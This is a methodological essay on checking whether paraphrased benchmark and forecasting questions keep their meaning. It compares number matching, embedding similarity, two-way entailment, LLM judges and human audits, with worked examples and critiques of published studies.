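Two of these instructions can cause errors. If the original asks "Which of these is not a mammal?", a model told to avoid negations may drop the "not" and reverse the question. The instruction to avoid fragments is a problem for HellaSwag, one of the question sets, because each question gives the beginning of a scene and four possible continuations. A model that completes the beginning may invent a continuation that points to one of the options or contradicts all of them.

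The prompt also doesn't mention numbers, dates, names or conditions. For mathematical problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which requires the rewriter to copy every number and formula, ask for the same final quantity, and not add or remove conditions, entities or units. A program then compares the numbers with those in the original and repeats the request until they match. This check catches missing numbers but doesn't detect when two numbers have been swapped.

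Some details are safer if the model doing the rewording never sees them. Bentham and Srikumar replaced each file path with a placeholder before the rewording and restored it afterwards, so that the model could not miscopy it. For a forecasting question, the tester can paste the equivalence standard's list of what must stay the same into the prompt.

### Six benchmarks and 34 models

Lunardi and colleagues used their prompt on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to computer science. GPT-4o mini wrote about 265,000 paraphrases and refused for only 31 questions. The researchers did not change the wording or order of the answer options. All 34 models they tested date from before 2025.

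On average, the models gave the same answer to all six wordings for roughly 70% to 85% of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. Their ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark, where 1 means an identical order.

If the paraphrases changed the meaning of the questions, these figures may not describe the models, and Lunardi and colleagues checked for such changes only indirectly. They found that the models gave more distinct answers as the number of wordings grew, and took this as a sign that the paraphrases varied the language while keeping the meaning. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so even random questions would produce that pattern. They also found the same average accuracy, 0.54, on the first and fifth paraphrases of each question. This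 shows that later paraphrases were no worse than earlier ones, but both groups could contain the same share of invalid paraphrases.

Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation and plan to check them manually. Until then, the lower scores may reflect models' sensitivity to wording, or paraphrases that changed the question so that the original answer no longer fits. Sensitivity to wording is probably partly responsible, because the 2026 study by Faghih and colleagues screened its paraphrases first and also found many answers that changed with the wording. That study doesn't show how much this sensitivity lowered the scores in 2025.

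### The same questions from three generators

Bentham and Srikumar measured how much the choice of generator matters. They had three open models reword the same 500 template questions, and they *audited* (manually checked) a sample of 50 questions in all three versions. They also compared how accurately other models answered each version. The first row of the table gives the accuracy on the original templates.

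| Generator | Equivalent | Unambiguous | Fluent | Accuracy of GPT-5.4 | Accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (template) | – | – | – | 49.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% | 43.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% | 39.1% | 27.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 2 points with GPT-OSS's paraphrases and almost 16 with Gemma's. A tester who used only Gemma's paraphrases would have concluded that Claude is extremely sensitive to wording. Invalid paraphrases may not explain the entire gap, because some of Gemma's valid ones may have been harder to understand. Bentham and Srikumar advise caution with results that depend on Gemma's or Qwen's paraphrases.

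Nearly all the paraphrases were good English, so a tester could not have used fluency to detect changes in meaning. The generator's size would not have helped either, since the largest of the three did worst (the numbers in the names give the size in billions of parameters). With only 50 questions, though, the difference between Qwen and Gemma could be partly chance.

In one published example, a fluent paraphrase reversed a condition in the question. The template was a question about oscillator experiments, limited to cases in which the oscillation stopped within 269.3 seconds. GPT-OSS kept this condition, but Qwen wrote "when oscillations have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds". In another example, Gemma kept the significance level of a statistical question but dropped the instruction to use a chi-square test, and a different test could give a different answer.

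The model that writes the paraphrases should also not be the model under test. Bentham and Srikumar found that models were generally more consistent on paraphrases they had written themselves, perhaps because a model can resolve its own ambiguities. Chataigner and colleagues used separate models for the two roles for a similar reason. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini both wrote the paraphrases and was tested on them.

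### Paraphrases that do part of the work

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases in a measure of whether a model reasons without showing it. They had a small Qwen model reword each of 200 questions twice, with instructions to preserve every number, the structure, the names and the correct answer. They then checked all 400 results.

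In 13 of them, or 3.25%, the numbers as written differed from the original. Singh and colleagues judged the quantities equivalent, for instance where "a decade" had become "10 years". That judgment is a little generous in one case, where "triple digits" became "above 99", which also includes 1,000. They conclude that changes of meaning are rare, but their check compared only numbers, so it could not have detected Qwen's reversed condition about the oscillators, where the number was correct. Another six paraphrases broke off mid-sentence, probably because the generator had a length limit.

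A paraphrase can also make a question easier without changing the correct answer. One original question described someone who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two, and its paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". The generator had done the subtraction, although it never saw the correct answer. Singh and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. A model that fails the original but solves the paraphrase has made a real mistake, but the mistake may be in arithmetic rather than in handling a new wording. A standard for paraphrasing reasoning questions should therefore forbid stating any result that the original leaves the reader to work out.

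The most common defect was repetition. For 138 of the 200 questions, the generator returned the same rewording twice, so the second one tested nothing new. This happened for 96% of the simple arithmetic questions, since there are few ways to ask what 8 times 6 is. For eight word problems, the rewordings were exact copies of the original questions. The tested models always gave the same output for the same input, so they could not be inconsistent on these eight problems.

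### Safe copies and free rewordings

Freer rewording exposes more faults in a model but also produces more invalid paraphrases. In AUGMENT, when the two generators replaced prepositions, DeepSeek changed 14% of the text and GPT-4o 7%, and annotators accepted far fewer of DeepSeek's versions. But the amount of change does not fully explain acceptance, since formal rewordings changed almost a quarter of the text and had the highest acceptance rate. A tester can therefore get more variety at little risk by changing the tone and sentence structure while leaving numbers, dates and conditions alone. Other generators, such as the one in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), are designed to find rewordings that make a model fail.

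Testers can enforce a distance from the original with a *lexical-overlap filter*, which measures how many words two texts share. One common measure divides the number of different words that occur in both texts by the number that occur in either:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

An upper limit on the overlap between a paraphrase and the original question removes near-copies, so the test misses fewer violations. But a larger share of the freer paraphrases that remain will usually be invalid, which means more false violations. A lower limit reduces false violations by removing some paraphrases that have drifted away from the question, but the test misses more real ones because the limit also removes valid paraphrases that would have tested the model hardest.

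Neither limit measures meaning. Take the question "Will the flood kill at least 100 people?" and three rewordings:

| Rewording | Overlap | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the flood kill more than 100 people? | 0.60 | No |
| Will the death toll from the flood pass 100? | 0.33 | No |
| Is the death toll from the flood going to reach 100 or higher? | 0.18 | Yes |

A lower limit of 0.5 would keep only the first rewording, which is invalid, and reject the only valid one. An upper limit of 0.5 would keep the valid one but also the second, which excludes a toll of exactly 100. Chataigner and colleagues had the same problem with ROUGE-L, a score based on shared words in the same order. They did not use it as a filter because changes of voice and formality scored too low. An upper limit still helps remove duplicates, as long as the tester checks the meaning separately.

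### Rewording the banana question

The reference wording from the written standard was "Will Cavendish bananas make up less than 50% of the world's banana exports, by weight, in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034?" These invented rewordings show what each method might produce.

| Method | Rewording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Template | In any calendar year from 2027 to 2034, will Cavendish bananas make up less than 50% of the world's banana exports, by weight? | Passes, but only the word order is new. |
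| Word substitution | Will Cavendish bananas account for under 50% of global banana exports, by weight, in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034? | Passes. |
| Word substitution | Will Cavendish bananas make up less than 50% of the world's banana production, by weight, in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034? | Fails. Many countries eat most of the bananas they grow, so the share of production can differ from the share of exports. |
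| Back-translation | Will Cavendish bananas make up less than 50% of the world's banana exports, by weight, in every calendar year from 2027 to 2034? | Fails. A single year below 50% is no longer enough for a yes. |
| Open prompting | Consider each calendar year from 2027 through 2034. Will there be at least one in which the Cavendish share of global banana exports, measured by weight, is below half? | Passes, and changes the most. |
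| Open prompting | Will disease push Cavendish bananas below 50% of the world's banana exports, by weight, in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034? | Fails. The share could fall for another reason. |
| Open prompting | Cavendish bananas dominate world exports today. Will they make up less than 50% of banana exports worldwide, by weight, in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034? | Reject. The correct answer is the same, but the first sentence supplies a fact that the model should have to recall. |
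| Named transformation (formal style) | Will Cavendish bananas constitute less than 50% of global banana exports, by weight, in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034? | Passes. |
| Named transformation (change of subject) | Will less than 50% of the world's banana exports be Cavendish in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034? | Fails. The rewriter dropped "by weight". |

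## Checking equivalence automatically

A tester with thousands of paraphrases cannot read them all, so a program usually does most of the checking. It can compare the numbers and names in the two texts, measure the similarity of their embeddings, run an entailment model in both directions, or use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to decide whether two texts are equivalent. Each method accepts some invalid paraphrases, but not always the same ones.

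### Comparing numbers and names

The program extracts every number, date and proper name from both texts and converts them to a common form, so that "half" matches "50%" and "the US" matches "the United States". It rejects the paraphrase if any item has been dropped or added. This check takes almost no compute and catches any rewording that turns 100 deaths into 1,000 or 2034 into 2035.

The program ignores how the items are related, so it accepts this pair:

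- "Will Brazil export more coffee than Vietnam in 2030?"
- "Will Vietnam export more coffee than Brazil in 2030?"

It would also accept all four rewordings of the banana question that failed in the last table, because each contains "Cavendish", 50%, 2027 and 2034. If it could not convert "half" to 50%, it would reject the most loosely worded valid paraphrase. A mismatch in the numbers is a good reason to recheck a paraphrase, but a match is weak evidence that it is valid.

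### Embedding similarity

The usual way to compare a and b, the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for two texts, is their *cosine similarity*:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' magnitudes. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. The tester chooses a threshold, such as 0.80, and accepts every pair that scores above it.

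This constructed pair would probably pass:

- "Which of these medicines is safe to take during pregnancy?"
- "Which of these medicines is not safe to take during pregnancy?"

The list of numbers describes the text as a whole, and these two texts have the same subject and differ by one word. Developers also train many embedding models for search, where a page about unsafe medicines is a good result for either question. Quantities cause the same problem, because "at least 100 deaths" and "at least 1,000 deaths" describe the same kind of event and the digits are a small part of the sentence.

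Raising the threshold may not help because, as with word overlap, a free but valid rewording can score lower than a near-copy with an added "not". In *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025) instead propose a score computed from a language model's likelihoods. They report that it ranks pairs by closeness of meaning better than the usual measures and depends much less on shared words.

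Average similarity over a whole test set is even less informative. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions altered with typos, odd formatting and paraphrases. They compared the embeddings of the original and altered questions for every type of alteration except paraphrases, and found an average similarity of 0.962. They take this as evidence that the alterations preserve meaning. But the average would hardly change if a few questions had lost a "not", since those questions would probably score high too.

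### Entailment in both directions

An *entailment model* reads two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. A tester can first turn questions into statements, such as "The flood will kill at least 100 people".

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, explain why one direction is not enough. They altered film reviews, news items and software bug reports to test small models that classify such texts. If the checker only asks whether the new text follows from the original, it can detect added information but not removed information. "The port closed on Monday during the strike" entails "The port closed on Monday", so the check passes although the strike has disappeared. Chen and Besenk therefore take the lower of the two probabilities:

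score(x, x′) = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)).

Some omissions make a statement stronger instead of weaker. "The port will close" claims more than "If the strike goes ahead, the port will close", so here the original follows from the rewording and not the other way round. A tester who runs only one direction will miss one of these two kinds of omission. The invalid rewordings of the banana question show the same pattern:

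| Change to the banana question | Does the rewording follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the rewording? |
|---|---|---|
| "By weight" left out | Yes | No |
| "Every calendar year" for "any calendar year" | No | Yes |
| "Will disease push" added | No | Yes |
| "Production" for "exports" | No | No |

A perfect entailment model run in both directions would reject all four. Real models make mistakes, and Chen and Besenk give an example. The original is "The movie is a masterpiece of cinema" and the altered version is "The movie is a masterpiece, despite being a disaster to some". The pair scored 0.78, although nothing in the original implies that anyone disliked the film. It may still have suited their test, which only required the review to remain positive.

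Human annotators checked a sample of the altered texts. The entailment model had accepted 189 of them, and the annotators agreed that 179 of these, or 94.7%, kept the correct label. However, the sample contained only 52 invalid texts, and the model had accepted 10 of them, almost one in five. It had also rejected 66 of the 245 valid ones. (The published table seems to have two column headings the wrong way round, since the counts give 94.7% only on this reading.)

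The threshold was only 0.08. Chen and Besenk chose it after seeing how many of the tested models' apparent failures remained as they raised it, and they acknowledge that choosing it based on the outcome may bias the result. They also added a filter for unnatural wording, because entailment models often overlook bad grammar. In one test, they deleted an influential word from each film review, and the model DistilBERT classified 17.57% of the altered reviews differently. Only 1.71% of the altered reviews both changed the classification and passed both filters.

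### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives both texts and a criterion for equivalence, and answers yes or no. It can compare questions without turning them into statements, and the tester can include the full equivalence standard in the prompt. Some testers also check the probability the judge assigned to "yes" and accept only confident verdicts.

A judge can recognise that the coffee question has been reversed, which the comparison of numbers and names cannot. But it may also accept two texts because they would usually serve the same purpose. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, print a pair that could fool a judge in this way:

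- "Don't let anyone in."
- "Prevent any unauthorized access."

Pinneri and Louizos treat the two instructions as paraphrases in a study of *guard models*, which classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. One such model, LLaMA Guard, gave the first instruction a safety score of 0.21 and the second 0.90. They count this as an inconsistency, but some difference in the scores may be justified, because a doorman who admits a guest with an invitation has disobeyed the first instruction but not the second.

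A judge that compares only content can also miss a change of tone that affects the result. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted models partway through their written reasoning and had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far. They compared 100 of the paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same. But the paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and the models reached the right answer less often when they continued from them. Such a paraphrase is valid only if the tester's standard doesn't cover tone.

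### A judge for forecasting questions

Paleka and colleagues used language models at almost every step of their forecasting test. They collected questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and had a model write more about events up to 2028. Each question has a title, a body with detailed resolution criteria, and a resolution date.

GPT-4o first screened these base questions. It rejected a question if the title did not fit the body, the criteria were unclear, or the question was not about real events. Of more than 500 questions from the forecasting sites, 242 passed. The authors reviewed questions themselves while developing this step and used their comments to improve the prompts.

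GPT-4o then turned the base questions into test tuples. For a paraphrase tuple, it wrote a second question with the same meaning and a new body, while a program set the resolution date. Other tuples combined two or more base questions. A model scored these combinations for relevance, to avoid absurd ones such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production.

Another model call checked each finished tuple and rejected it if the questions did not have the intended relation. For a tuple of opposites, for example, it checked whether the resolution criteria of one question were the negation of the other's. The forecasting models received the questions only after this check, one at a time. Most models answered the questions in 500 tuples for each of ten consistency checks.

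The checker saw the resolution criteria as well as the titles, so it could detect when two questions had similar wording but different rules. Setting the dates by program also removed one source of error. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate below 5% for the answers to their news questions, but they don't give one for the tuple check in their description of the pipeline. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the failed paraphrase checks were false violations. GPT-4o was also one of the forecasters they tested.

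### A judge combined with an entailment model

Faghih and colleagues put more filters between the generator and the test. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question. The prompt includes either a random tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or inquisitive.
2. A program divides the number of words the two texts share by the length of the shorter text, and discards the paraphrase if the result is 0.8 or more. This removes near-copies.
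3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions are interchangeable, carry the same assumptions and can be answered in the same way, with no constraint added or removed. It replies only yes or no.
4. An entailment model, BART-large-MNLI, compares the questions in both directions. The paraphrase must reach 0.75 each way.

The factual questions came from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and the mathematical ones from GSM8K and MATH-500. The 13 tested models answered with as little randomness as possible. A program compared the mathematical answers, and four language models graded the factual ones as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

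Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. One of the models, Qwen-3 1.7B, had an accuracy of 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wordings and by majority vote. The two gave different results for 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions on which a model received at least two different grades across the wordings. For GPT-4.1 this share was 29.7% on SimpleQA and 15.1% on GSM8K, and the highest for any model was 47.6%. Larger models were generally more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering, but neither kind was fully stable.

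Two further measures show how far accuracy can depend on wording. *Reliable capability* is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, and *latent capability* is the share it answers correctly in at least one. Ordinary accuracy lies between them, in some cases 30 points below latent capability. Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have knowledge they fail to retrieve, since a free-text answer is rarely right by luck. But a single invalid paraphrase can lower reliable capability by changing the question, or raise latent capability by giving away part of the answer.

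They also had models write paraphrases of SimpleQA questions before answering them, and did not check the paraphrases separately. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but partly because they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### What people and stricter judges changed

To validate the filters, five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs for GSM8K, 94.6% for MATH-500, 96.9% for SimpleQA and 98.0% for TruthfulQA. Faghih and colleagues don't make clear whether the sample included pairs that the filters had rejected. If it contained only accepted pairs, the annotators considered between 2% and 8% of them invalid. The results would then show how many invalid paraphrases remained,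 but not what share the filters had removed.

They then repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second judge, keeping a paraphrase only if both judges accepted it. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. For six of the models, the table gives the *mismatch rate*, the share of questions on which the original answer and the majority answer differ.

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
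|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.69% | 2.08% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12% | 2.69% | 2.91% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |
| *Paraphrases per question* | *8.44* | *4.37* | *7.30* |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the strictness of the filter. This is true of the general pattern, since every model still changed some answers. But with GPT-5 as the second judge, the rate of changed answers fell by about a third for GPT-4.1 and by half for GPT-4.1-mini, while the weakest models' rates barely moved. A likely reason is that weak models make so many real consistency errors that a few invalid paraphrases hardly affect their totals, whereas false violations can be a large share of the few reported for strong models. The numbers are small,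 however, with GPT-4.1-mini's count falling from roughly 26 questions to 13.

The choice of judge seems to matter more than the number of paraphrases it rejects. GPT-5.4-mini removed almost half of the paraphrases and GPT-5 about one in seven, yet filtering with GPT-5 lowered the rates of all three GPT models in the table more. GPT-5 may have been better at finding the invalid paraphrases. The comparison is imperfect because a majority over four wordings is less stable than a majority over eight, and an overly strict filter also removes valid paraphrases on which a model really fails.

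### High agreement when few pairs are invalid

A checking model needs a measured error rate, and agreement with human annotators is the figure that papers usually report. It can be misleading if the sample contains few invalid pairs. Let π be the share of invalid pairs, d the share of those that the judge detects, and r the share of valid pairs that it wrongly rejects. Its agreement with the correct verdicts is

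(1 − π)(1 − r) + πd.

A judge that detects every invalid pair scores 50 points higher than one that detects none if half the pairs are invalid, but only 0.2 points higher if 0.2% are.

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 2,400 altered questions, 100 for each combination of six benchmarks and four alterations: typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words. An alteration counted as harmless if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to find it. GPT-5 judged all but five harmless (99.8%). In those five, the alteration either damaged an important expression, such as "greater than", or deleted an "of" or "to" and made the relation between two quantities unclear.

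Three experts labelled 35 items for each combination, or 840 in all. They agreed with one another on 89.2% of the items and with GPT-5 on 94.0%. Romanou and colleagues call the agreement with GPT-5 strong, but if only 0.2% of the alterations were harmful, a judge that approved everything would have been right 99.8% of the time.

GPT-5 may even have missed most of the problems that the annotators saw. It disagreed with them on 6% of 840 items, or about 50. If the 840 items were among the 2,400, GPT-5 had objected to at most five of them, so in at least 45 of the disagreements the annotators saw a problem that GPT-5 did not. The annotators may have been too strict, but we can't tell from the agreement rate.

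These 2,400 items were not paraphrases. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and rated them from 1 to 5. Human annotators gave about 98% of the paraphrases a 4 or a 5. Romanou and colleagues added deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, so that the lower ratings would also be used. GPT-4o's rating matched the rounded human average in 83.3% of cases, but the rank correlation was only 0.447. Adding bad paraphrases is a good way to test a judge, but a paraphrase with low similarity to the original is easier to catch than one that replaces "at least" with "more than".

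The tested models' results provide some indirect evidence that these paraphrases mostly preserved the correct answers. Averaged over the six benchmarks, three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 4.6 to 5.7 points. If many paraphrases had changed the correct answer, Claude should have lost accuracy too, so most of GPT-5's loss is probably due to its sensitivity to wording. Typos lowered accuracy more, by 4.3 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5.

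### Testing the judge on near misses

A judge can do well on a sample full of obvious cases and still fail on pairs that are almost equivalent, as the guard-model study shows. In that study, a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the original responses, paraphrased them, and then judged its own paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested it as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs from STS-B, which people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted a rating of 4 or more as equivalent. The table is calculated from their published counts.

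| Human rating | Pairs | Pairs the judge accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 706 | 18 | 2.5% |
| From 3 to below 4 | 335 | 90 | 27% |
| 4 or more | 338 | 193 | 57% |

The judge rarely accepted clearly different sentences, but it accepted more than a quarter of the near misses. Near misses are the invalid pairs a paraphrase generator is most likely to produce, because it seldom turns a question into an unrelated one.

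Pinneri and Louizos write in the main text that the judge's precision, the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, was over 90% on high-similarity pairs, but their appendix gives 64.1% at the rating of 4 that they adopted. Precision reached 92% only when they required the judge to be at least 98% confident, and it then accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. A rating of 4 also allows minor differences in meaning, so precision under a strict standard would be lower.

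Precision on the study's own paraphrases could be higher than 64%, since a generator told to preserve the meaning should produce a larger share of valid pairs than STS-B contains. Even so, the main measure is sensitive to single errors. Of the responses that LLaMA Guard's larger version confidently rated unsafe, half had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. One invalid paraphrase per response would be enough to produce this result. Pinneri and Louizos also used two sets of paraphrases that people had written and verified, but the paraphrases in these sets share a purpose more than a meaning. One set treats "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" and "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" as equivalent.

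A tester can measure a judge on more relevant cases by taking valid pairs and adding one known error to each, such as a dropped condition, a swapped comparison or "by" in place of "before". The share of these pairs that the judge accepts is a better guide than its overall agreement. Chen and Besenk's figure of 10 accepted out of 52 invalid texts measures the same thing for errors that arose naturally.

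### Errors that the models share

A judge's error rate on general test pairs may not apply to the paraphrases it has to check. Suppose a generator writes 100 invalid paraphrases, and the judge checking them misses 20% of invalid pairs in general. If its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, it will miss about 20. But if the generator changed "by 2035" to "before 2035" because it treats the two as the same, a judge built on the same model will probably do so too, and might miss 60. The STS-B figures for Qwen do not measure this effect, because Qwen did not write the sentences in STS-B.

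Adding a second judge has the same limit. The probability that both miss an invalid paraphrase is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Two judges that each miss 20% of meaning changes would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same ones. The judges that Faghih and colleagues combined are all OpenAI models, so their agreement does not rule out a shared error. The entailment model and the human annotators in that study are more independent. Chen and Besenk also used an entailment model separate from their generator, but acknowledge that the two stages may still have related biases.

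If the model under test also treats "by" and "before" as the same, it gives the same forecast twice and passes, so the test doesn't reveal that the paraphrase is invalid. A more careful model from another developer gives two slightly different forecasts, and the test may record a violation. Shared errors can therefore favour models related to the generator, which is another possible reason why Bentham and Srikumar found models more consistent on their own paraphrases.

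In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them, took the test, and helped to grade the factual answers. It also had the lowest mismatch rate of the 13 models on both mathematical collections. Shared misreadings could explain this, but it was also the most accurate model on both collections. If shared misreadings had protected it from false violations, the filter with GPT-5 should have lowered the other models' rates more than its own. Instead, its rate fell by the largest proportion. These figures therefore show no sign of such protection, though they rest on few questions. Using a different model for each role would avoid the doubt.

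### Stable verdicts

An LLM judge's verdicts may depend on wording, just as the answers under test may. In a study by Subasic and colleagues, models used as graders became much less consistent when the grading instructions were reworded. A tester can look for this instability without new paraphrases by submitting the same pair several times or by swapping the two texts. The order of the texts doesn't affect whether they are equivalent, so the swapped pair must get the same verdict.

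Rewording the judge's instructions is a less certain test, because the new instructions may set a stricter or looser standard. But if a pair passes under one version and fails under another, its equivalence is doubtful, and the tester can discard it or have a person check it. The tester still needs to measure the judge's error rate, because a judge that answers "yes" to every pair is perfectly stable.

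## Checking equivalence by hand

People have to judge the doubtful pairs and provide the labels used to measure an automatic checker's error rate. Their time is expensive and they make mistakes, so the tester has to plan which pairs to show them and what to ask.

### A model case: household commands

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household. An agent reads what is in the room and carries out a command such as "put a book in sidetable". The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash reword each of 226 commands in 29 ways, producing 6,554 paraphrases. Some change how the speaker asks ("is the book in the sidetable yet?"), some rename the objects ("put a novel in the end table"), and some do both. The agents' success rates fell by between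 21% and 52% of their original values.

Before running any agent, Kim and colleagues audited 328 pairs, or 5% of the total, drawn from all 29 types:

1. Three researchers judged every pair without consulting one another.
2. They answered yes or no to the question of whether the two commands ask the agent to do the same thing. A yes required the same object, place, number of objects and handling (cleaning, heating or cooling). A command that was too vague to tell counted as a no.
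3. They had a list of the objects and places in the simulation, to consult if they were unsure what a new name referred to.
4. Their instructions gave no expected result and no hint of which answer would favour the benchmark.
5. The authors then adjudicated every split vote by checking the pair against the list of objects.

All three raters accepted 289 of the 328 pairs and split on the other 39. The authors judged 30 of the 39 equivalent and eight ambiguous about which object the speaker meant. They also counted the remaining pair as a failure because it replaced "fork" with "tine", which is only part of a fork. In total, 319 pairs (97.3%) passed.

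### What the raters should see

Testers should build the equivalence standard into the question they give raters, rather than just ask whether the two texts mean the same thing. *Hallucination-R1* let raters accept a pair only if the paraphrase did not add, remove or change key entities, relations or conditions. For the banana question, a tester could ask, "Is there any set of export figures for which these two questions have different correct answers? If so, give one." A rater who has to look for a counterexample reads more closely, and the adjudicator can check any counterexample the rater gives.

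Raters may need reference material because equivalence can depend on facts outside the two sentences. In most kitchens, a pot can be called a "saucepan", but ALFWorld contains both a pot and a pan, so the word could mean either. For a second benchmark, which simulates science tasks, Kim and colleagues also listed the properties that a paraphrase must leave unchanged, such as melting point and the unit of temperature. Raters of forecasting questions need the resolution criteria.

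All raters should get the same instructions. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines lowered the raters' agreement (kappa) from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters had confirmed that the task was the same.

Raters should not see one another's verdicts, the automatic checker's verdict or the tested model's answers. Kim and colleagues used volunteers from their own research group, who could probably guess which answer the authors hoped for. Outside raters would have been better, but the audit ended before the first agent ran, so the agents' results could not have influenced it.

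The tester can check the raters with control pairs whose correct verdict is known. Wahle used control questions to confirm that annotators had understood the task, and no annotator got more than one question about preserved meaning wrong. Romanou and colleagues mixed deliberately poor paraphrases with the real ones so that raters could not recognise them by position. As with an LLM judge, the most useful controls contain one small error, such as "more than" in place of "at least".

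### Split votes

One rater can't reveal a disagreement, and two can't settle one. A third gives a majority, but a majority vote is a poor way to find subtle errors. Suppose each rater independently notices a certain kind of error with probability s. The probability that at least two of three notice it is

3s² − 2s³.

If s is 0.4, a majority of the three raters rejects only 35% of the pairs with this error, fewer than a single rater would. But at least one rater objects to 78% of them, so a tester who wants a sound test should examine every pair to which anyone objects.

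In Kim and colleagues' audit, a majority vote would have passed 324 pairs, five more than they accepted after adjudication. They therefore sided with a single rater against the other two in at least five cases. The raters rarely objected to the same pair. They raised 43 objections on 39 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa, calculated from these counts, is only about 0.05. Kappa is often low when nearly all pairs are valid, because raters who almost always say yes often agree by chance. Still, a lone objection could be a slip or a real error that the other two raters had missed, and only adjudication could show which.

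In the audit of the science tasks, adjudication had the opposite effect. Three new raters judged 145 pairs and split on eight. The majority rejected three pairs, but the authors rejected only one, in which "jam sandwich" had become "sandwich". The authors had built both benchmarks, so they had an interest in the outcome. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, used a safer arrangement, in which a third independent annotator settled the only disputed item among 50 pairs.

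### Keeping the doubtful pairs

Kim and colleagues kept all nine rejected pairs in the benchmark. They argue that "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg are archaic but real synonyms, and say they also wanted to test understanding of rare words. They add that removing the science pairs people find hardest would make the benchmark easier without correcting an error.

The nine pairs were also worth keeping because the audit covered only 5% of the paraphrases. At the same rate, the unread 95% contain about 170 more of these pairs. Deleting the nine would have changed almost nothing and made the audited sample look cleaner than the rest.

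But the defence of rare synonyms does not apply to "saucepan", a common word that is ambiguous in this household. An agent that fetches the pan has made a reasonable choice, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. Kim and colleagues told their raters to reject commands that were too vague, so this pair is invalid by their own standard. In a consistency test, the pair could produce a false violation.

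The nine invalid pairs are too few to explain the agents' failures. Every published example replaces the name of an object, as do about 113 of the 328 pairs. If all nine belong to that group, 8% of it is invalid, which would account for only a small part of the drop in success. The larger agents trained specifically for ALFWorld succeeded on 76% to 96% of the original commands, but typically on less than 20% when a synonym replaced the object's name.

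Kim and colleagues could have avoided choosing between keeping and deleting ambiguous commands. They built the paraphrases by inserting new object names into reworded commands, so the same name can appear in many paraphrases. They could have checked the list of names once, marked every ambiguous command in the benchmark, and reported results with and without those commands. When paraphrases are not assembled from parts, a tester can still mark the doubtful pairs in the audited sample and report that sample's results with and without them.

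### Which pairs to check

| Plan | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | All the invalid pairs that the raters notice | Cost, and tired raters |
| A random sample | An estimate of the share of invalid pairs | The unread pairs keep their errors |
| Only pairs that produced violations | False violations | Errors in all other pairs stay hidden |

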